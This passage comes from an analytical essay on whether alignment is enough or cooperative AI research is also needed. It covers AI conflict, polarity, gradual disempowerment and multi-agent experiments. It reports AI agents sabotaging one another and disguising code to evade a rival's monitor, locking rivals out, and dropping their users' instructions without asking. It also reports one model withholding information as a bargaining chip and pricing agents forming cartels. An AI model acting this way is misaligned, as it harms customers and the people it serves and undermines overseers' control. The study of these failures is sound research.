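A sceptic can answer that advanced systems will invent ways to prove such facts and to bind themselves to promises. Clifton and colleagues agree that these abilities would prevent some conflicts, but see two barriers. First, while several AI powers are still rising, competition may make it risky to adopt the necessary tools. For example, a system that opens itself to inspection may reveal its weaknesses along with its intentions. Second, proving what a complex system will do may take more computation than the parties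 have. The dispute is therefore partly about timing, because AI systems might be able to fight a destructive war before they have the means to avoid one.

Proof and commitment cannot prevent every conflict. Commitment races can still leave two systems bound to incompatible demands. A system may also be spiteful, meaning that it treats harming its rival as a goal in itself, and training can produce spite by accident. Suppose a developer trains two agents together and keeps whichever scores higher. An agent that gives up 1 point to make its rival lose 3 improves its relative score by 2, so selection favours it. If both agents end up spiteful enough, there may be no deal that both prefer to conflict, however well they negotiate.

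Defenders of alignment can fairly argue that spite is an alignment problem, since an agent that harms others against its principal's wishes is misaligned. Clifton and colleagues reply that research on spite may still help if alignment fails. A developer that cannot control exactly which goal a system acquires may still be able to make a cruder change, such as no longer rewarding agents for beating each other.

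Some dangers can also remain even if alignment succeeds. A principal might deploy a system whose design rules out the commitments it later needs, or a catastrophe might cut the system off from the people who could correct it. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* adds that AI systems that follow their users' intentions inherit their users' disputes, and act on them too fast for human institutions to step in. It also claims that no AI could settle these disputes, because none would have everyone's consent. That goes too far, since people who distrust each other often accept an arbitrator, and they might accept an AI one. The point about speed is stronger, because a system could make a reckless threat and carry it out within seconds, before its principal could veto it.

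An AI that is good enough to run a war should also be good enough to warn that the war will be ruinous, so a government would seem to have little reason to give control of a war to a system that cannot foresee the result. But leaders may misjudge the system. It may outperform people in many fields and still be poor at bargaining with other AI systems, and a government that fears its rivals may not wait for tests of that skill.

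Clifton and colleagues accept that such disagreements are mostly about how likely the conflicts are, how much they would destroy, and how many alignment would prevent. They show that research on conflict could make a difference, but not that it would do more good than the same effort spent on alignment. Sceptics can also argue for waiting, because aligned AI assistants could soon do the research much faster than people. This is a good reason to postpone questions that can wait, but it applies less to commitments that developers or their systems might make before such assistants are available. Clifton and colleagues consider preventing disastrous early commitments one of the two most promising research directions, along with finding out where spite and similar preferences come from.

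### Whether several powers will last

Cooperation takes at least two parties. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) or several will shape the future, a question they call the "polarity problem". They have in mind systems that seek power for themselves, rather than obedient tools of rival companies.

They tentatively think several superintelligences would be safer than one. Suppose each new system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many systems survive, about a tenth of them will share humanity's values, and people might protect themselves by joining coalitions, as small states do.

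This argument depends on the systems failing independently. With ten independent systems, the chance that at least one shares humanity's values is 65%, but if all ten come from the same flawed training method, they may all fail. A friendly minority might also be too weak to protect anyone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" in a long conflict among the systems. If such a conflict is likely enough, gambling on a single system could be safer.

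Their model of which outcome will arise uses three lengths of time. The leader is ahead of the runner-up by *L*, preparing an attack takes *A*, and preparing a defence takes *D*. Each system also needs a time *T* after it comes into existence before it can start preparing either one. The leader's attack is ready at time *T* + *A*, and the runner-up's defence is ready at *L* + *T* + *D*. The leader therefore wins if

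*A* < *L* + *D*.

*T* cancels from both sides. If the lead is 15 days, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes 3, the runner-up has its defence ready on day 18 and survives. If the lead is 60 days and an attack takes 6, the runner-up is defeated long before it can defend itself.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show that someone who expects a lead of months and attacks that take days should put the chance of a single winner at 92% or more. They chose these expectations to illustrate the method, so the figure is not a forecast. But they do think attacks are fairly likely to be quicker to prepare than defences, at least at first. If a computer system has 100 hidden flaws and each side finds one at random, the defender has a 1% chance of having repaired the flaw that the attacker uses. The balance may shift once defenders can find nearly all the flaws.

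A leader that could win might still choose not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 60 and a failed attack at 40. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 33%. If retaliation or a loss of trade reduces the value of a failed attack to 0, the chance has to be above 60%. Having more rivals also discourages an attack. A leader with a 90% chance of defeating each of five rivals, independently of the others, has only a 59% chance of defeating them all.

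The model also implies that systems are less likely to attack when they don't know whether they are ahead. This conflicts with a common aim of cooperative AI, which is to help agents reveal private information so that they can reach a deal. The conflict arises because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the systems cannot bargain, since the leader could not credibly promise to spare a runner-up that made concessions. When no promise can be trusted, openness mainly helps the leader learn when it is safe to strike. Research on commitment could therefore matter a great deal, but developers who introduce transparency before commitments are credible might make an attack more likely.

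The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that even a modest lead could end the contest between AI projects. In an example that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote, a project takes a year to advance from human-level ability to strong superintelligence. It needs nine months to reach a crossover point, after which its progress speeds up, and only three more to finish. A project with a six-month lead therefore finishes while its nearest rival is still three months short of the crossover point, which gives it an enormous lead in capability.

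In the timing model, this acceleration makes no difference because the result depends only on *A*, *L* and *D*. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that the result would change if the chance of a successful attack depended on how capable the two sides are. That assumption seems more realistic, since a defence that stops an equal may not stop a vastly more capable attacker. Bostrom's argument therefore still holds despite their objection, as long as progress accelerates and the leader is willing to use its advantage.

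Some people would welcome a single winner. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* sets out the case that the United States should use its lead to secure Enlightenment values worldwide before China catches up. With many AI powers, more people could build weapons that threaten civilisation, and any of the powers might try to take over. But a single authority could make its own values permanent, and the struggle to control it might favour its most ruthless members. Rivals with nuclear weapons might also strike first if they expected someone to take over. Even people who favour a single winner therefore have some reason to care about cooperation, because a leader that could prove it would spare its rivals would give them less reason to strike first.

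Other sceptics think defence matters more than coordination. They argue that better coordination is not necessarily the remedy for coordination failures in a world of many powers. Someone with a powerful AI might want to kill as many people as possible, and no deal would satisfy them. Defence does not need an enemy's consent, and AI can help with it by finding and repairing software flaws, for example, or by helping to develop protection against engineered diseases. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* cites seL4, the core of an operating system, which gives each component only the access it needs. Mathematical proofs show that its components stay isolated from one another, and vehicles that used it withstood attacks in a test by DARPA, the American military research agency.

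These sceptics are right that cooperation research offers little protection against someone who wants nothing that others can give. But strong defences don't make cooperation unnecessary. Those who discover a flaw have to share it before others can repair it, and a country that becomes immune to retaliation can attack more safely, so its defences may alarm its rivals. Defence also affects whether there will be anyone to cooperate with, because a shorter *D* helps the runner-up survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein favour giving defenders a head start for this reason, and because the same protections would help people against a hostile AI.

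### Trade among AI systems that leaves people out

Even with strong defences and a peaceful balance of power, companies could still hand control to AI through ordinary business decisions. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how this could end in human extinction without any single culprit.

In Critch's main story, companies begin to use AI that can do most of a manager's job, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies negotiate faster than others and increasingly trade among themselves, until they form a "production web" that needs no outside help. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can show in court that they do harm. Regulators lose track of what the companies are doing, and even company boards can no longer tell whether their companies serve people. By the time people understand the danger,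 they depend on the production web too heavily to shut it down. The web gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

Critch retells the story with changes, such as engineers losing their jobs before managers do, or banks automating to keep up. In one version, governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and the others follow or fall behind. The ending stays the same because competition rewards whoever produces faster. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same result whichever agents carry out each step. Changing one company therefore does little, because another will take its place.

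A faster version shows why better cooperation among AI systems might not help. Three automated organisations cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. They avoid war by agreeing to divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors. The agreement is a success for the three organisations, but it leaves no room for people.

Critch uses the story to warn about cooperation that serves only the AI systems taking part, but still sees value in cooperation research. Critch proposes giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside and reducing competitive pressure, partly through more cooperative ways of dealing with one another. Critch also praises Dafoe and colleagues' *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* for connecting multi-agent research with concern about catastrophic risks.

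Many alignment researchers would say that these companies' AI systems are simply misaligned, since the owners end up dead. A loyal AI manager would have warned its board, and a few powerful governments could then have agreed to stop the process. The counter-argument is that each system can be loyal enough at every step for its owner to keep using it. Each owner sees that automating further is the best response to competitors, even though all the owners would prefer that nobody did.

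Much then depends on how far looking after people slows growth. Suppose that one group of companies reinvests everything it earns, while another spends 5% on human needs, which lowers its growth rate by 5%. When the first group has grown 10,000-fold, the second has grown about 6,300-fold, so it is still a major force. But if keeping people in charge of decisions halves a group's growth rate, it grows only 100-fold in the same time. Feeding people may be cheap in a rich economy, while waiting for them to understand and approve every decision may slow growth severely. People could therefore keep their comforts for a long time after losing control.

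### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop this possibility into a broader argument that requires neither a sudden jump in capability nor AI systems that conspire. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other reason is that companies and governments need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they have reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. This second influence is easy to overlook because every known society has had it.

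Payments for labour have made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI replaces most workers, money will no longer flow mainly to workers, and companies will have less reason to produce what those people want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to represent its citizens. Each change makes the others harder to reverse, because companies that profit from automation can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

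Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people may grow richer through investments or a basic income but have less and less say over the economy. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

The argument does not show that people would fail to respond. While they still have power, voters could tax AI companies and share the proceeds, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might benefit from redistribution. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they combine gradual disempowerment with uninterrupted progress in AI. That combination needs defending, because AI development relies on working states, markets and supply chains. If these decayed badly, progress might stall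 before people had lost all influence.

### Whose welfare counts

A cooperative AI researcher can reply that an outcome is not jointly beneficial if it ruins everyone outside the deal. Suppose a deal earns two automated companies 10 each and costs the public 30. Joint welfare rises by 20 if only the companies count, but falls by 10 if the public counts too. If joint welfare includes everyone, the production web is collusion, which a researcher who wants to promote cooperation should try to prevent.

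The wider definition sets a better goal but gives no one a reason to pursue it. Cooperative AI takes the parties' wishes as given, so what each side gets from a deal depends heavily on what would happen without one. Suppose a company earns 100 with its workers and 40 without them. The two sides have 60 to bargain over, and an equal split gives the workers 30. If AI lets the company earn 95 without them, only 5 is left to share and the workers get 2.5. Better bargaining would help both sides reach the new deal smoothly, but it would not restore what the workers lost.

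Cooperative AI is more useful at the level of owners and governments. If they all prefer to keep people in charge but each fears falling behind, they face the kind of social dilemma the field studies. Tools for verifying one another's restraint could help. Clifton and colleagues note that research on cooperation could also help self-interested principals commit to building AI that cares about others. Such an agreement would have to come early, while the principals still control their systems and governments still need their citizens. It would also have to give weight to the interests of people who own no AI and have little to bargain with.

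### What evidence could settle

Experiments can test part of the claim that alignment is enough. Researchers could give increasingly capable models private information and the power to make binding threats, then measure how often they end up with outcomes worse for both sides than an available agreement. If these failures disappear as models improve, without any training for cooperation, the case for dedicated research on cooperative AI becomes weaker. Failures that persist even when each model faithfully serves its principal would mean that alignment alone is not enough. Such tests would be less informative about a real crisis, where the stakes are higher and systems may have more to hide.

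Outsiders can estimate some of the quantities in the polarity debate, such as how far apart the leading developers are and how long AI takes to exploit a software flaw compared with how long defenders take to repair it. But they cannot observe in advance whether a system with a decisive lead would attack. Whether a single power would be worth its dangers also depends on how one weighs permanent bad rule against a continuing risk of war.

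Gradual disempowerment should have measurable effects, but wages, the most obvious measure, could mislead. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as automation advances and then collapse before it is complete, so rising wages would not refute their argument. Labour's share of income and governments' dependence on taxes from wages would be more informative. So would attempts to take decisions back from AI, if researchers recorded what companies and public agencies gave up to do so. None of these measurements can establish whose welfare ought to count.

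## Whether capable AI systems cooperate without being trained to

Some sceptics consider training for cooperation unnecessary because they expect capable AI systems to cooperate anyway. Since 2024 researchers have tested that prediction by placing language models in many situations where it could fail. Comparisons between older and newer models are hard to interpret, because the newer model is usually more capable and its developer has also trained it differently. Outsiders often can't tell whether that training involved other agents.

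### Sharing a resource that can run out

In GovSim, an early test from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five copies of a language model fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, so the group can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish population collapses. GovSim's pasture and pollution games follow the same rules. A model's score is the number of its 15 runs that last 12 months.

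GPT-4o survived in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47%, GPT-4 Turbo in 40% and GPT-4 in 7%. Smaller models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B survived in none. Adding a newcomer that pursued only its own profit reduced GPT-4o's survival rate to 33%.

More capable models clearly did better in GovSim. Its main weakness is that agents can empty the lake through either greed or bad planning, and the result looks the same. Even a selfish agent has a reason to leave some fish for next month. Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their catches.

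Newer models have done better in some versions of the game. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, a 2026 study that adapts GovSim, GPT-5 sustained the resource in all five of its runs. But GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini did too, so the change in the game must explain part of the improvement.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested a harder version, with less encouraging results. Each of the five agents had to catch 7 units per round or draw on its savings, and an agent that ran out of both starved. The lake could supply 50 units per round, and the group needed only 35. Across eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, only 52.5% of the 40 groups got through 12 rounds without starvation. When agents could write laws as short programs and vote on them, the figure rose to 75%, although the difference was no longer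 statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

When the lake shrank until it could not feed everyone, the laws saved only 2.5% of groups. Rehm counted a group as successful if nobody starved, even if it had expelled members. Letting the models reason at length raised the success rate to 27.5%, but all eleven successful groups had expelled members. Giving the group a shared reserve also raised the rate to 27.5%, and ten of those eleven groups kept all five members. The main measure scores groups that expelled members the same as groups that kept everyone, which weakens the experiment as a test of cooperation.

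### When helping costs nothing

Agents in GovSim give something up when they catch less, but Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that sacrifice in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Ten copies of a model worked for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Each held some of 100 pieces of information and always had two tasks, each needing four pieces. Agents could request and send any number of pieces for free, and they kept copies of what they sent. A finished task earned $10,000 for the agent that submitted it, but every agent was instructed to maximise the revenue of the whole system. A simple program completed 204 tasks by always asking for information, sharing it and submitting finished tasks.

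To separate unwillingness from inability, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time:

- **Automated requests.** The system asks for every missing piece on the agents' behalf, and the agents decide whether to share. A low score points to unwillingness.
- **Automated sharing.** The system truthfully answers every request, and the agents only have to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. A low score points to inability.

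They also tried three remedies. One was an explicit protocol that told agents to request everything they needed, send what others asked for and submit tasks immediately. Another paid the sender $1,000 for each piece shared, a tenth of the value of a task. The third hid other agents' revenues, public notices and the agent's own earlier notes, with mixed results: GPT-4.1 mini's output more than doubled, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 15%. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the simple program's 204:

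| | Normal | Automated requests | Automated sharing | With protocol | With payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

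OpenAI's o3 performed almost perfectly when it didn't depend on other agents' willingness to share information, but very badly when it did. About 39% of its private reasoning notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote such notes. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but often failed to ask for what it needed.

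The payment nearly tripled o3's output, so o3 was able to share but did so far less without an incentive. GPT-5 mini also seemed unwilling to share, but it improved more with the protocol than with the payment. It may only have needed an explicit instruction that maximising the system's revenue meant answering requests. Someone who thinks alignment is enough could therefore count these failures as poor instruction-following, which developers already work to improve.

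These results do not perfectly separate unwillingness from inability. Automating requests should only make an agent's work easier, but o3-mini's score fell from 50% to 17%. Its agents also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they had all the information, compared with 95% normally, so withholding cannot fully explain the drop. The automatic requests may have distracted the agents.

Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.16) between a model's output and its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. But with only eight models, the usual margin of error runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. The experiment shows that a more capable model can cooperate less, but it doesn't rule out a general trend in either direction.

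### Coding agents as teammates

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a more realistic test, with 652 programming tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same software project. The features are compatible, but they usually require changes to the same parts of the code. The agents work on separate copies of the project and can send each other messages. They succeed if their combined code passes the tests for both features.

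Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, with each agent building one of two features, succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both. Exchanging messages reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. The researchers read 50 failed attempts and attributed 42% to agents ignoring what their partner had said it was doing, 32% to broken or uncheckable promises, and 26% to poor communication, such as unanswered questions. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four.

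The main weakness is in the tasks. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 183 of the 652 as broken. If no agent could pass those, a score of 25% on the full set corresponds to about 35% on the rest. Excluding them would also raise the scores of single agents, so it does not explain the gap.

Newer scores are much higher. Du and colleagues' system solved 79% of the remaining tasks, the best reported result for a system of equal partners. Their agents turn recurring problems into rules that software enforces, such as requiring another agent to review any change to shared code. On 47 of the tasks, used to compare set-ups with the same model, a single agent solved 26 and a pair with enforced rules solved 28, a difference that could easily be luck. But ordinary pairs again did worse than a single agent, so the rules seem to have made up for what the agents lost by working together.

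Agents have a further reason to clash when they work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five recent models in 77 scenarios. In one set of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent, and all the agents shared a computing budget too small for every job. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result, while a team with one agent per researcher achieved 30%, even though the agents could talk to each other. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

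GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value, so a high group score does not prove that the agents cooperated.

Clear instructions also helped in a simulated clinic, where each patient's agent sought an urgent appointment in a full calendar. Adding three rules raised the Opus 5 teams' score from 70.5% to 95.3%, above a single agent's 84.3%. The single agent receives everyone's requests directly, so part of the teams' shortfall without the rules comes from having to pass information between agents rather than from a failure to cooperate.

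Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) covers larger groups, all made up of Claude models. In one experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Anthropic measured how much of the agents' proposed code ended up in the game and how much they worked on the same files. With 80 agents, the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and completed most of their changes. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

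In another experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 software projects, coordinating through a forum. The Mythos Preview group found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 using about a quarter as much computation. But the separate agents were restricted to part of the code, and within that part the two methods used similar amounts of computation per flaw. The task also made cooperation easy, because one agent's mistake did not spoil another's work.

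### Incompatible instructions on one project

Anthropic's most revealing experiment put agents into direct conflict. Three copies of a model worked on the same machine, each assigned to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. Nobody told them about one another. Anthropic ran this 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time, and recorded how the conflict ended.

All the models soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised their own code as another agent's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its version report itself as TypeScript so that a rival's monitoring program would leave it alone.

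Anthropic distinguished four endings:

- **Force:** one agent locks the others out, for example by removing their access rights.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents give up.
- **Truce:** all the agents agree on a resolution.
- **Unsettled:** the conflict is still going on when time runs out.

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models (Anthropic's most capable class) settled within two hours, and 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many truces, agents apologised in notes left with the code, removed their sabotage and asked a person to decide.

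A truce requires an agent to realise that the others are also following instructions rather than attacking it. Anthropic thinks the older models kept escalating partly because they failed to consider this. Greater capability may help with this reasoning, but it also makes sabotage quicker and more effective. The Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, and Anthropic concludes that a model's capability and its willingness to cooperate are separate.

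The experiment's main weakness as evidence about capability is that Anthropic changed both the models' abilities and their training between generations. All three agents were also copies of one model, which may have helped them understand one another. Agents from rival developers might not reach a truce as easily.

### Whether a truce after a lockout is cooperation

The 98% figure for Mythos 5 includes truces that followed a lockout, which are hard to classify. While all three agents have access, each can undo the others' work, so all can gain from a deal. Once one agent has locked the others out, the other two get nothing without its consent and will accept almost any terms. Such a truce may be peaceful, but it reflects the earlier use of force.

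The agents can still cooperate after a lockout, though only after a serious failure, if the winner gives up its advantage before the parties settle the terms. If it restores access, removes its sabotage and asks a person to choose the language, the lockout no longer affects the result. If it keeps control until the others concede, the outcome is closer to a surrender. Anthropic reports that in some Mythos runs the agents first ended the conflict by force and then reversed this, which is better than a surrender but worse than a truce without a lockout.

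Some agreements also left out the agents' users. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to see which language ran fastest, and the losers handed the project to the winner. The agent working in Rust had suggested measures that looked neutral but would probably favour Rust. The losers kept their word, which is a useful ability, but they dropped the instructions of two of the three users without asking those users, who didn't know about the contest.

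For agents that act for rival companies or governments, the lockout itself could be disastrous, because it would look like a cyberattack and the other side might retaliate before anyone offered a truce. A test of cooperation should therefore record what agents do before any agreement, as well as whether they reach one.

### Prices, conformity and trust

Anthropic also found that AI agents colluded on prices, which customers would not want. Between three and eight agents sold the same product, bought it at the same wholesale price and were told to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not communicate directly, they still used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny. The agents colluded without being trained to, but because they were told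 to maximise profit, we can infer little about how they would behave if told to compete fairly.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. In one run of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward. Agents sharing a job queue sent it 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. These cases show how a habit that is harmless in one agent can cause trouble when thousands share it. Most of them are single observations, though, and agents with different histories or from different developers should vary more.

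Two further experiments tested whom the agents trust. In the first, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, which the agent could discover by comparing reports. Newer models generally did better. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The scouts followed a script, so the experiment did not test liars who adapt.

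The second experiment required agents to trust a lone dissenter. Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts everyone knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Over 400 runs per model, Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time and the other models' groups 17–36%. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, so the groups that chose wrongly had failed to share or believe what their members knew. All four agents wanted the right answer, so the test measures how well agents pool information, not how they act when their interests clash.

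### Weighing the two readings

The best evidence that cooperation improves with capability comes from tasks in which agents share a goal. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) tested coding agents in three such games, including Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. In Hanabi, the agents scored up to 21.93 out of 25 with copies of themselves, compared with 17.5 for the best earlier system based on language models. Weaker models did worse, both with copies of themselves and with unfamiliar partners. The results of GovSim and Anthropic's test with the four-agent groups fit this pattern.

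When interests partly clash, how much a model cooperates seems to depend more on its developer than on its capability. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models from seven developers played 38 games and made about 827,000 decisions. The models were similarly good at coordinating, but their rates of cooperation in games such as the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did.

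Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. These opposite trends suggest that capability alone does not determine cooperation. Anthropic's results, taken alone, would suggest that capability helps, since its larger models cooperated about 70% of the time and its cheaper ones about 40%.

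Models that cooperate at similar rates can do so for different reasons. In the last round of a ten-round game, when nobody can punish a defection, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most earlier rounds but never in the last. The study's main weakness is that it uses textbook games, which models may recognise from their training data, so their choices may not carry over to real negotiations.

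Experiments that change one ability within a single model avoid comparing models that were trained differently. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o played a one-round game in which it could contribute money to a common fund or earn more by keeping it. When the researchers made it reason through five or six steps first, its cooperation fell by about 60%. Longer memory can have a similar effect. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see one past round and in 25% when it could see 80, while Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated. Both experiments show that an added ability can reduce cooperation, though they used simple games and models that are now old or small.

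The evidence suggests that capability helps agents carry out a joint plan they already want, and may help them see that a conflict is pointless. It does not reliably make them want to cooperate when they would gain more by defecting, and o3's behavior suggests that it may not do so even when helping requires no sacrifice. Explicit rules and small payments often help, so anyone who can set the rules for all the agents involved can use them to encourage cooperation. When the agents belong to rival developers, there may be no one in that position.

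The truces between Mythos 5 agents are the hardest result to explain under this narrower claim, because the agents' instructions really did conflict. The agents may have cooperated because models begin to do so once they are capable enough, or because Anthropic trained Mythos 5 in a way that encourages it.

### An experiment that would separate them

A developer could settle much of this by varying capability and training for cooperation independently:

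1. Train models of several sizes from the same family on the same data, leaving out any training on interactions with other agents.
2. Make a second version of each model with added training for cooperation.
3. Test both versions in unfamiliar settings, some with shared goals and some with conflicting ones, and with partners from other developers as well as copies.
4. Record whether agents reach a good outcome, whether they use force or deception first, and whether the people they act for would accept the result.

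If the versions not trained to cooperate do so more as they grow more capable, and eventually match the trained versions even when goals conflict, then cooperation training is unnecessary. If they improve only when goals are shared, or the gap between the two versions stays the same, capability is not enough. Without step 3, the models may just be recognising a familiar game or predicting what a copy of themselves will do.

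The experiment would be expensive, and only organisations that train large models could run it in full. Researchers could run a smaller version with open models, but a result from small models might not hold for the most capable ones. Anthropic's results support this concern, since the share of groups that pooled their facts correctly rose from at most 36% to about 85% with a single model.

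## Whether cooperation can be taught without teaching collusion

Training AI systems to cooperate may also help them cooperate against people. Suppose two agents sell the same product and each chooses a high or a low price, with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 3 if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. These payoffs leave out the customers, who pay more when both agents charge the high price. The behavior that sustains cooperation in this game also sustains a cartel, because an agent that reciprocates, keeps its word and punishes defection will hold the high price for as long as its rival does.

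The outsiders harmed by collusion can include the people the agents work for. Agents that support their teammates are useful to their owner, but they may also cover for a teammate that breaks the owner's rules.

### Downsides of cooperative skill

Dafoe and colleagues described three downsides of better cooperation in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. First, it can hurt those it excludes. Reputation systems on illegal online markets help criminals trust each other, for example, and bidders who coordinate can cheat an auctioneer. Second, the skills agents use to cooperate can also help them coerce, because an agent that understands what others want can find weaknesses to exploit. Third, cooperation often depends on coercion and rivalry, so it is hard to train without them. Contracts work partly because courts punish those who break them, and competition between groups has often taught people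 to cooperate within their own.

Dafoe and colleagues still expected large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill to do more good than harm. The cooperating parties benefit by definition, while gains in coercive skill partly cancel out, as when two chess players both improve. This reasoning is less reassuring about collusion, because the victims of a cartel may have no capable agents of their own.

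They also suggested looking for skills that help more with cooperation than with coercion. Contracts that bind several parties might be safer than devices that let one party bind itself, since making a threat usually requires only the latter. But a contract that binds several sellers is what a cartel needs, so a skill that is hard to use for threats may still be easy to use for collusion.

### Language models that keep prices high

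Economists knew before language models arrived that simple learning programs can settle on prices above the competitive level. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) traces the worry to experiments from 2020, in which programs learned to do this by trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices instead. The models quickly reached high prices and profits, although nobody had told them to collude. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions greatly affected how much they charged, and concern about starting a price war helped keep prices high.

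Sellers can also collude by dividing a market between them. Language models did this in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where they decided how much to make of each of several products.

More recent models still do this. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) reports that in markets with three sellers, all three frontier models tested kept prices above the competitive level, while the small open models mostly charged less than that. The comparison involves few models, but it fits the idea that collusion takes skill.

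The same experiments cast doubt on reading the agents' written reasoning as a safeguard. The researchers measured how closely each model's reasoning matched its behaviour and found no sign that models with more faithful reasoning colluded less. GPT-5 had the most faithful reasoning and was the second most collusive, after Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent can honestly explain why it is keeping its price up without describing this as collusion.

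### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI security company Andon Labs, several agents run competing vending machines at the same location. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel there to fix prices.

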